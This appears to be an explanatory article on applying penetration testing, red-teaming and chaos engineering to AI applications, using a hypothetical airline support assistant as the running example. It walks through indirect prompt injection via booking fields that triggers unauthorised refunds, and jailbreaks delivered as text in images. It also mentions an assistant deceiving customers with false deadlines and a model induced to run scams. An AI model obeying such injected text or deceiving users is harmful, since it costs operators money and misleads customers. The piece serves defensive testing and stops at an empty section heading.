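# Stress-testing AI systems with red-teaming, penetration testing and chaos engineering

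## Penetration testing, red-teaming and chaos engineering, and what changes when the target is an AI system

Penetration testing, red-teaming and chaos engineering are ways of learning how a computer system fails by attacking it, or breaking parts of it, under controlled conditions. Penetration testers and red teams act as attackers, while chaos engineers cause faults, for example by switching off a machine or delaying a message, and check whether the service as a whole keeps working. All three practices were developed for ordinary software, whose behaviour programmers specify in code. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies have also used them to test applications built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Much of the older practice still applies, but it relies on assumptions about software that do not hold for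 language models.

### Penetration tests

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in an agreed target. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four phases. In planning, testers and managers set the goals and agree in writing on the rules of engagement, which specify what testers may touch and when, and when they must stop. In discovery, testers identify which machines respond, what runs on them, and which programs have known flaws. They then attack, and often return to discovery after a success because access to one machine reveals others. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document that describes each weakness, rates its risk and tells the owner how to reduce it.

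Penetration testing aims to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw. A scanner can flag an outdated program, but a penetration tester shows that somebody could use it to reach the customer database. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) ranks penetration testing as deeper than a broad scan for known flaws but shallower than a full red-team operation. Greater depth means less coverage. NIST acknowledges that testers have limited time and can use only permitted techniques, while attackers have neither restriction.

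### Red teams

A red team starts from a goal and pursues it as a realistic adversary would, by any route the rules allow. NIST's entry for *red team exercise* describes an attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, and its entry for *red team* adds that the team should also show what works for the defenders. Penetration testers hired by an airline might list the flaws in its booking site, while a red team might try to stop check-in on a holiday weekend. The red team might never touch the booking site if a phone call to the help desk is enough.

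*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Analysts at the RAND Corporation kept the colours during the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems.

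The term "red team" has taken on a broader meaning in AI. An AI red team may emulate a specific attacker, or it may look for harmful behaviour in general, such as dangerous medical advice, without any adversary in mind. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the label as so broad that it now covers both automated test suites and manual testing by skilled people. Majumdar and colleagues object that the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in the model alone and neglects the system and the people around it.

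*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional papers reported a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning with the client, scanning, or attacks on the surrounding software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial testers do, but the gap between the two communities is wide.

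### Chaos engineering

Around 2010, Netflix moved its service onto rented machines in Amazon's cloud, where any machine can disappear without warning. Its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off live machines at random. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) compares this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it. Netflix ran Chaos Monkey during business hours, with engineers standing by, so that the same failure at three in the morning would not cause problems.

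Random breakage grew into a method. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, and the *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method last updated in 2019, set out the same four parts:

1. Choose a measurable output that shows the system is behaving normally, its steady state.
2. Predict that the steady state will continue, both in a group that suffers a fault and in a control group that does not.
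3. Introduce a fault that could happen in real life, such as a crashed server or a cut connection.
4. Compare the groups, and try to prove the prediction wrong.

Netflix measures steady state by the number of videos that customers start each second. Basiri and colleagues illustrate the method with the bookmark service, which records where a viewer stopped. Engineers pick a small percentage of users, split them into two equal groups, and make every bookmark request fail for one group. The player should then start the video from the beginning, so the engineers predict that both groups will start videos at about the same rate. If they do not, starting a video depends on the bookmark service, which the engineers had assumed was not essential.

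Fault injection, which means deliberately causing an error, a delay or a wrong value, is much older than chaos engineering. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* that chaos engineering is distinct because it is done in the live service. Predicting how the system will respond matters at least as much, since it turns a breakage into an experiment that can prove the engineer wrong. Experiments on live traffic can disrupt the service for real users, so chaos engineers try to keep the blast radius small, meaning how much of the system and how many users an experiment can affect. According to Harguess and Ward, penetration testers of AI systems usually avoid this problem by attacking a copy.

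### The parts of an AI application

A hypothetical support assistant for an airline answers questions from the airline's policy library, looks up bookings, and can issue refunds of up to $200. The language model is only one part of this system.

| Part | What it does | In the airline assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text in response to text | Writes the replies and decides what to look up |
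| System prompt | Gives the operator's standing instructions | Sets the tone, the rules and the refund limit |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents and places them in the model's input | Finds the relevant passages in the policy library |
| Tools | Let the model act through outside software | Booking lookup and refunds |
| Memory | Carries information from earlier exchanges | Notes on the customer's last complaint |
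| Ordinary software | Does everything else | Website, login, payment service, logs |

A customer writes that she missed a connection and wants a refund. The application combines the system prompt, some policy passages, any stored memory and her message into one long text. The model responds with either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software, in this case for her booking. Ordinary code carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again. After a few rounds, the customer has an answer or a refund. A system that works through a task in steps like this, calling tools as it goes, is called an agent.

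The $200 limit could sit in the system prompt, in the code of the payment service, or in both. A tester needs to know which, because a customer may persuade the model to ignore an instruction in its prompt, but a check in the payment service's code applies whatever the customer says. Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers do not care whether the weakest link is the AI or the software around it.

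Researchers have used similar assistants as test cases for some time. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes an airline agent that books, changes and cancels flights and handles refunds and compensation under a written policy.

### What breaks the old methods

An AI assistant may decide differently when asked the same question twice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, through 26 airline support tasks five times each. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero where the supplier allowed it. Some variation remains even at zero, for instance from rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is.

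The consistency score for a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails is perfectly consistent and scores 1. A model that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. Average consistency across the tasks was low for all the models, and the newest were not reliably better.

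Because a model's behavior varies between runs, a penetration tester may not be able to reproduce an attack reliably. Suppose an attack on the refund tool works one time in five. A tester who tries it once will miss it 80% of the time, and one who tries it five times will still miss it about a third of the time. Chaos engineers have a related problem, because a difference between the group with the injected fault and the control group may just be the model's usual variation.

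Testing, as NIST defines it, also requires comparing actual with expected behaviour. The expected behaviour is easy to state for the payment service, where a refund of $201 must fail, but nobody has a list of correct replies to everything a stranded passenger might type. The policy in *τ²-Bench* requires the agent to get an explicit yes before it changes a booking, which a program can check fairly well. The policy also forbids subjective recommendations, and somebody has to judge whether a reply contains one.

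Benchmark designers tend to score what they can check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline task, counts an attempt as successful when the reservations database ends in exactly the right state and the customer has been told every required fact. A language model also grades compliance with the policy, but that grade does not count toward the score, so an assistant could skip the confirmation and still get full marks. Even a fixed answer key is hard to write. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in the other 24.

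Ordinary software has this problem too, in a milder form. Basiri and colleagues point out that specifications for large distributed systems are never complete, so they monitor one output that indicates the health of the whole system. This works for video streaming because a film either starts or does not. Zhang and colleagues state that chaos engineering tests resilience, not whether the software's answers are correct. But an AI application can fail by giving incorrect answers. If the airline assistant loses access to its policy library, it may keep answering fluently and on time from what its model learned in training. Some of those answers would be wrong, but every conversation would finish and no alarm would sound.

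The older methods also assume that a system can tell commands from data. The model, however, receives the airline's instructions, the customer's message, the policy passages and the booking record as one stretch of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the model's input to redirect it. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result, and the attacker then doesn't need to interact with the assistant. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, acknowledge that researchers have developed ways to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data, but consider the separation fragile, especially in multi-step tasks.

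The assistant has used a tool it was entitled to use, but on behalf of the wrong person. This doesn't fit the usual idea of a successful attack, because the attacker has stolen no password and entered no server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose counting an attack as a penetration when an adversary can feasibly get the AI to behave in a way that defeats the system's purpose. They ask for an explicit threat model that specifies who might cause harm, with what access, by what route and to what effect. This requirement excludes ordinary errors, such as the assistant misquoting a baggage fee without any prompting from an attacker.

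Flaws in AI systems are also harder to fix than flaws in conventional software, which usually need only a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Developers also usually can't identify the part of the model that caused a failure. Training may teach the airline's model to ignore one form of injected instruction but leave it vulnerable to another.

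Sinha and colleagues also point out that security engineers have faced this problem before. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking particular attacks, making attacks harder and adding further defences. For the airline, that means assuming that somebody will eventually fool the model and enforcing the $200 limit in the payment service. This assumption also changes how testers report what they find.

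### Hallucination and manipulation

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the material given to the system. The airline assistant hallucinates if it tells a customer that she has 90 days after her flight to claim a reduced bereavement fare, when the policy library allows no claims after travel. A very similar error led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although the airline's own web page ruled out requests after travel. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case cannot be used to estimate how often language models give wrong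 answers.

Manipulation has two senses, and they call for different tests. The first, manipulation of the system, means getting the AI to act against its operator's or user's intent through what it reads. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in the special-requests field of a booking, so that when the assistant looks up the booking, it pays a $200 refund that the fare rules do not allow. Penetration testers and red teams already know how to think about this kind of failure, which has an attacker, a route and a loss.

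An AI system manipulates users when it steers their beliefs or choices by flattery, pressure or deception. Suppose an airline owes a customer cash for a cancelled flight, and its assistant tells her that a travel voucher is her best option and that the offer expires in ten minutes, when there is no deadline. The customer loses out, and the airline may even save money. This can happen without an intruder for a penetration test to imitate or a broken component for a chaos experiment to reproduce. The usual health metrics would not reveal the problem, because they would show a satisfied customer and a closed case.

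## Setting the scope, the threat model and the rules of the test

Testers could check the airline assistant for wrongful refunds, leaked bookings, invented fare rules or pressure on customers, and each of these has several possible causes. They can't test everything, so before the test starts, they and the airline agree on which harms matter, who might cause them, and what the testers may do during the test.

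### Planning backwards from harm

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the scheme that the team uses for its threat models:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the testers imitate.
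- **Tactics and techniques:** the stages of an attack, such as scouting the target, and the methods used at each stage.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that follows.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from impact, although it comes last in the scheme. In their experience, a team is more likely to find something that matters in practice if it starts with a possible harm and works back to the ways it could happen than if it starts with attack methods.

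A refund that the fare rules do not allow can be paid only if the payment service accepts a request for it. The model normally sends that request, prompted by something in its input: the customer's message, a field in the booking record, a passage from the policy library, or a note in memory. An attacker could also bypass the model and send a request straight to the payment service. That makes five routes to test, and a tester who only chats with the assistant would never try the last one.

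The actor need not be hostile. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, whereas Allahbakhsh and colleagues' proposed definition of penetration requires an adversary. For the airline, the scheme can describe either kind of threat.

| Part of the scheme | Hostile threat | Accidental threat |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant with its booking and refund tools | The assistant with its policy library |
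| Actor | A fraudster with a cheap, non-refundable ticket | A bereaved customer who has to fly tomorrow |
| Tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection through the special-requests field of a booking | None: she asks an ordinary question about reduced fares |
| Weakness | The model treats text in the booking as an instruction, and the payment service checks the amount but not the fare rules | Retrieval misses the relevant passage, and the model answers anyway |
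| Impact | The airline loses up to $200 per booking, perhaps many times over | She buys a full-price ticket, expecting a refund that she cannot get |

The fraud depends on two weaknesses, so the airline can block it by fixing either one. Fixing the payment service is safer, because its code will apply the fare rules every time.

How serious the accidental threat is depends on how often customers ask such questions and how often retrieval fails. A red team can show that the failure occurs but is badly placed to measure how often it occurs. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish red-teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which observes a system in regular use to establish the extent of those failures.

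Testers can then shorten the list by considering what the model can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller models cannot, so testing a small model for instructions hidden this way would probably waste effort. Greater ability can also create weaknesses. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following users' instructions, which may make it easier for users to bypass their safeguards through prompts.

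How a model is used matters as much as what it can do. The same model could do far more damage summarising patient records than helping novelists. The airline's model supplier has never seen the refund tool, so the airline cannot rely on the supplier's test results.

### What the testers may touch

Tests of a model alone are easy to repeat, and their results are relevant to every product built on that model. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a bare model may not work against the finished application. They add that a team that ignores the filters, databases and other software around the model will probably miss weaknesses an attacker would use. The airline should test the whole system, and use tests of the model alone to explain what it finds.

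The airline also has to decide how much access to give testers. They might get only the chat window that customers use or, at the other extreme, the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input will push the output in a chosen direction. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well and sometimes better.

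If the airline rents its model from a supplier, it has no weights to give the testers, but it can still share the system prompt, the list of tools and each tool's permissions. A real fraudster would not start with this information, but may have months to work it out, while the testers may have two weeks.

Testers should run most attacks on a copy of the service, where a successful fraud moves no money. The copy has to match the original closely, with the same model version, documents and tool permissions. If its imitation payment service approves every request, for example, the testers will report frauds that the real one would have refused. Other failures appear only in live use. Majumdar and colleagues point out that real traffic can overload a system in ways not seen during development, and that real users behave differently from what developers imagined. The airline could therefore follow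 the main test with a smaller one on the live service, in which testers use only their own accounts and bookings.

The rules of engagement should also specify when to stop. The airline's testers might stop and call a named manager if they see a real customer's details, real money moves, or the queue of waiting customers starts to grow. They also need a rule for when to give up on an attack that hasn't worked. If an attack works one time in a hundred and each attempt is independent, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Testers and client should agree in advance on the number of attempts and what counts as a success, or the result will partly depend on how persistent the tester was.

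Sinha and colleagues list duties for both the client and the testers. The client should protect good-faith testers from legal action and let them publish their findings after a grace period. The testers should stay within the agreed limits and disclose weaknesses responsibly. When the work involves eliciting abusive or disturbing text from a model, Sinha and colleagues also want limits on the testers' exposure to it and support afterwards.

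### Inside and outside testers

A company's own testers know the system and can start early, but they may share the builders' assumptions, and they report to the same management. Outside testers are more independent, but they depend on the company for access and often for permission to publish. Some companies use both. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft supplements its own red team with an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts.

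AI companies have recently tried to ease this trade-off by bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Before that, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may have been using the model internally for months and some of the worst failures could happen then. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, and evaluators can't examine those controls just by chatting with the model. Apollo Research is an evaluator that wants this access, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about internal use is still sound.

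In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

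METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, showed how much a right to redact can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

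OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for the pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

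One of the four agrees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and sets out the conditions in unusual detail:

- Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December with a handful of models and selected internal tests.
- They can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
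- OpenAI covers computing costs but pays Transluce nothing.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models.
- Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full report without redactions.

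The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these conditions, because risks during internal use are a large part of the reason to embed evaluators. The committee will see those results, but it is part of the same organisation.

In a longer pilot, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls placed on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report a refusal to attest. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice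 of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, looks a lot like contract work.

The pilot still goes further than earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through a remote connection to the model, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Publication has been the hardest point to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before findings are published.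 Security researchers have long accepted such temporary delays, but redactions may be permanent.

An airline hiring a penetration tester faces the same questions on a smaller scale. Before the test, it should settle who will receive the full report, what it may remove from any public version, and who will resolve any disagreement with the tester.

### One discipline or two

Outside access helps only if the people who get it know what to look for, and few teams can test both a language model and the software around it. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to merge with conventional, or cyber, red teams. Their main evidence is the gap between the published work on each, which an earlier review at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute documented.

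All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but they omitted planning, scanning and the analysis of weaknesses that comes before an attack. The cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better but omitted the AI. At the airline, a team that worked as the AI papers describe would discover that the model obeys text in a booking, but might never learn whether the payment service would have refused the refund. A cyber team might test the payment service thoroughly and never think to test the special-requests field. The comparison probably exaggerates the divide, because researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to describe a contract with a client.

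Sinha and colleagues give other reasons for merging besides the counts. They point out that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by adding the right controls. Only a team that examines the whole system can detect either case. They also think extending existing cybersecurity methods would be faster and cheaper than inventing new ones, and note that the field has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices.

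Conventional threat modelling would also make AI research more disciplined. Critics have faulted work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, for not asking whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search. Better disclosure habits might help too. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

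Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI is different in kind from other software. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not distinguish between AI and other software.

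That reply is a good reason to send one team to test the airline, but it is less helpful in deciding who should receive reports of flaws. A jailbreak may work on models from several suppliers, and possibly none of them can issue a patch. Sinha and colleagues themselves expect such flaws to need longer timelines and more coordination. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but they favour centres that would pass reports of AI flaws to every affected developer. They concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends heavily on their users. Joint teams with some separate reporting arrangements would fit the evidence better than a complete merger or split.

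### Testing before there is a product

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI companies mostly test models they have already built, whereas red-teaming began as a way of challenging a plan before anyone committed to it. They propose red-teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Tests of the model itself would continue alongside this work, and each would inform the other.

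At inception, the airline's red team would ask whether the job needs AI at all and what the assistant must never do. It might ask whether the assistant should issue refunds or only prepare them for a clerk to approve. At the data stage, the team would ask who can edit the policy library. During maintenance, it would ask whether the answers are getting worse as fares and rules change. If a later test showed that the model follows instructions written in bookings, the team would return to the design and ask why customers can write freely in a field that the model reads.

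This work needs lawyers, managers and customer-service staff as well as engineers, and Majumdar and colleagues want them to collaborate rather than compete to find clever breaks. They do not report a trial of the full scheme, so its cost and benefit are unknown. Much of it also resembles ordinary risk management, and calling it red-teaming stretches an already broad term. The complaint still holds for the airline, because whether a clerk approves refunds will probably affect its losses more than any improvement in the model's resistance to injected instructions. That decision is easiest to make before anyone writes the code.

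### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some testing compulsory, with different requirements for models and for the systems that use them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

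Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. The article does not mention chaos engineering, but injecting faults is one way to gather evidence of resilience.

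These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

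An assistant that answers questions and refunds tickets is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The model's supplier may have to do adversarial testing, but that testing need not cover the airline's refund tool, policy library or $200 limit.

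## Running a penetration test on an AI application, stage by stage

The hands-on work can begin once the airline and its testers have agreed on the scope and rules. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NIST's 2008 handbook covers the five phases from reconnaissance to impact assessment in just two, discovery and attack. OWASP's finer division suits a system that can store what an attacker tells it and spend money on the attacker's behalf.

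LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* suggests that many organisations should begin with a penetration test based on the system's architecture and fix the basic weaknesses before a red team attacks. LevelBlue is a security firm that sells both penetration testing and red-teaming. The airline's assistant is new, so its testers start with the architecture.

### Reconnaissance

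As in a conventional test, the tester searches the airline's website, login and payment service for machines and programs with known flaws. Harguess and Ward extend the inventory to data sources, training data, and models with their versions and settings, and call the result an AI bill of materials. Suppliers rarely disclose their training data, so an airline that rents its model will have to leave some lines blank, and the tester should record which ones.

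There is no list of known flaws for a system prompt that the airline wrote last month, so the tester also has to learn how the assistant behaves. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the OWASP manual, described the manual's phases when a draft came out for comment in July. One technique is fingerprinting, which can mean inferring a model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. The airline can save time by naming the model, but fingerprinting is still a useful check. If the result doesn't match the model the airline named, the supplier may have replaced the model, or the application may be sending some requests to a cheaper one.

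The tester might also ask the assistant which tools it has, but should check the answer against the application's code, since the model may list a tool that doesn't exist or leave one out. LevelBlue asks clients for architecture diagrams, test accounts and access to logs. Without the logs, a tester who sees the assistant decline a refund can't tell whether the model refused or the payment service rejected the model's request.

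Before attacking anything, the tester should ask the assistant some ordinary questions several times each and save the answers. These give a baseline for judging later whether an attack caused a strange reply. The evidence from this phase is the dated inventory, the baseline conversations, and the exact model version, settings and system prompt that produced them.

### Mapping the attack surface

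The attack surface is every point where an outsider can reach or influence the system. A conventional tester lists the web forms, file uploads and network connections, and marks the trust boundaries, where information from untrusted people reaches parts of the system that act on it. Developers can reliably guard some of these boundaries. A parameterised query, for example, gives a database its command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Respan, a software vendor, points out that language models have no equivalent. The tester therefore has to trace each piece of text that reaches the model and find out who can write it.

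| Text that reaches the model | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Anyone who uses the chat | Throughout the conversation |
| Booking records, including names and special requests | Customers, travel agents and partner airlines | After a booking lookup |
| Policy passages | Airline staff, and anyone whose text they paste in | When retrieval selects them |
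| Replies from the payment service | The payment company, and customers if a reply repeats something they typed | After a refund request |
| Memory notes | The model, summarising what customers told it | In later conversations |
| System prompt | The airline's developers, and customers if the code inserts their details | Throughout the conversation |

A tester who works only from the chat window will see the first of these channels and may miss the rest. The model writes its memory notes from customers' words, so the notes deserve no more trust than the customers do, even though memory looks internal. Even the system prompt may contain outside text. If the code inserts the customer's name into it, anyone who can edit that name can write part of the airline's instructions.

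The tester then lists the tools. Each tool uses credentials, such as a key or a service account, that determine what it can do in other software. These credentials often allow more than the job requires, as in this hypothetical example.

| Tool | What the job requires | What the credentials allow | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search | Reading published policies | Reading the whole library, including staff guidance | Internal documents |
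| Booking lookup | Reading the customer's own bookings | Reading any booking | Other passengers' details |
| Refund | Paying up to $200 where the fare rules allow it | Paying up to $200 on any booking | Money |
| Memory | Saving notes about the customer's complaint | Saving any text, with no expiry date | An instruction that lasts |

Six channels and four tools give 24 combinations. The testers should start with those where outsiders can write the text and the tool's action is hard to reverse, such as special requests combined with refunds.

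OWASP calls giving a model too much authority "excessive agency". Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, reports that it rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. This edition is the first to use incident data, with records of 6,639 incidents determining a quarter of the ranking. Practitioners' opinions determined the rest, so the list partly reflects what security professionals worry about.

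Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP project and works for a security company, recommends several limits on authority, each of which would protect the airline from something different. If the booking lookup ran under the customer's own login, an injected instruction could not fetch a stranger's booking. That restriction would not stop the refund fraud, because the fraudster is using his own booking, so the airline also needs a check between the model and the payment service, or a clerk who approves each refund.

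The two tables are the main evidence from this phase. For each entry, the tester should note whether it comes from the code, a document or a trial. Documents about permissions are often out of date, so the tester should try the important permissions with a test account.

### Exploitation

In this phase, a conventional tester uses a flaw to show what an attacker could do with it, and one demonstration is often enough. Because a model's behaviour varies, the airline's tester needs to repeat the attack and record how far each attempt got.

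NeuralTrust lists prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning of training data or document libraries, copying a model by querying it, and attacks hidden in images or audio. The airline can leave some of these out of its test. It does not train the model, so the supplier is responsible for poisoned training data, but the airline is still responsible for poisoning of its policy library.

To test the refund fraud, a tester makes a booking on the copy of the service, writes an instruction in the special-requests field, and then asks the assistant an ordinary question about baggage. The assistant looks up the booking. Suppose the tester does this 50 times, and the logs show that the text reached the model in all 50 runs, that the model sent a refund request in ten, and that the payment service paid all ten.

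These counts suggest three possible repairs: the airline could keep the special-requests field out of the model's input, make the model less likely to follow instructions in that field, or have the payment service check the fare rules. A count of the ten refunds alone would be less useful, so the tester should also record the 40 runs that produced no refund and the state of the booking and payment databases before and after each run.

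The same weakness in the model would do much less harm with a more limited refund tool. If the assistant could only answer questions, the injected instruction might produce a confusing reply. If it could only prepare refunds for a clerk to approve, the instruction would waste some time and perhaps lead to an occasional mistaken approval. If it could pay any amount to any card, the same ten lapses would result in a serious theft.

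### Simple attacks and ordinary flaws

Two of the five case studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues show that an attack may need little sophistication. In one, Microsoft's red team examined an application that used AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. Because of a flaw in that version, an attacker could upload a specially made video that caused the server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. The developers fixed the problem by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

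In the other, the team tested a model that accepts images as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the request appeared as words in a picture. The testers didn't need access to the model's weights or any mathematical optimisation. If the airline later lets customers attach photographs of receipts, its testers will need to add that channel to the map and should not assume that safeguards on typed text will cover it.

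Microsoft's team also combined weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used handwritten prompt injections to learn about an application's internal code, get the model to write a script that called that code, and extract private user data. Optimising the wording of a single prompt would have added little, because the damage depended on the application running the model's script. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their preference for simple methods on experience rather than a measured comparison, so it is a good guide to where to start but does not prove that optimised attacks are unnecessary.

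The other three case studies concern harm that doesn't require a break-in. The team tested whether a model could run an automated scam, how a chatbot responded to people in distress, and whether an image generator showed gender bias. The scam test is another example of a model's weakness becoming more serious because of the system around it. After getting the model to accept a deceptive goal, the testers connected it to ordinary speech software, and the combined system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

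NVIDIA's AI red team treats traditional software flaws as a separate category from weaknesses in the model and the potential for abuse. It warns that several tools for developing models, including MLflow and TensorBoard, have no login by default. Anyone who can reach one of these tools over the network may be able to use it. NVIDIA puts security testers and data scientists on the same or adjacent teams, and reports that both groups have learned from the arrangement.

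### The intrusion at Anthropic

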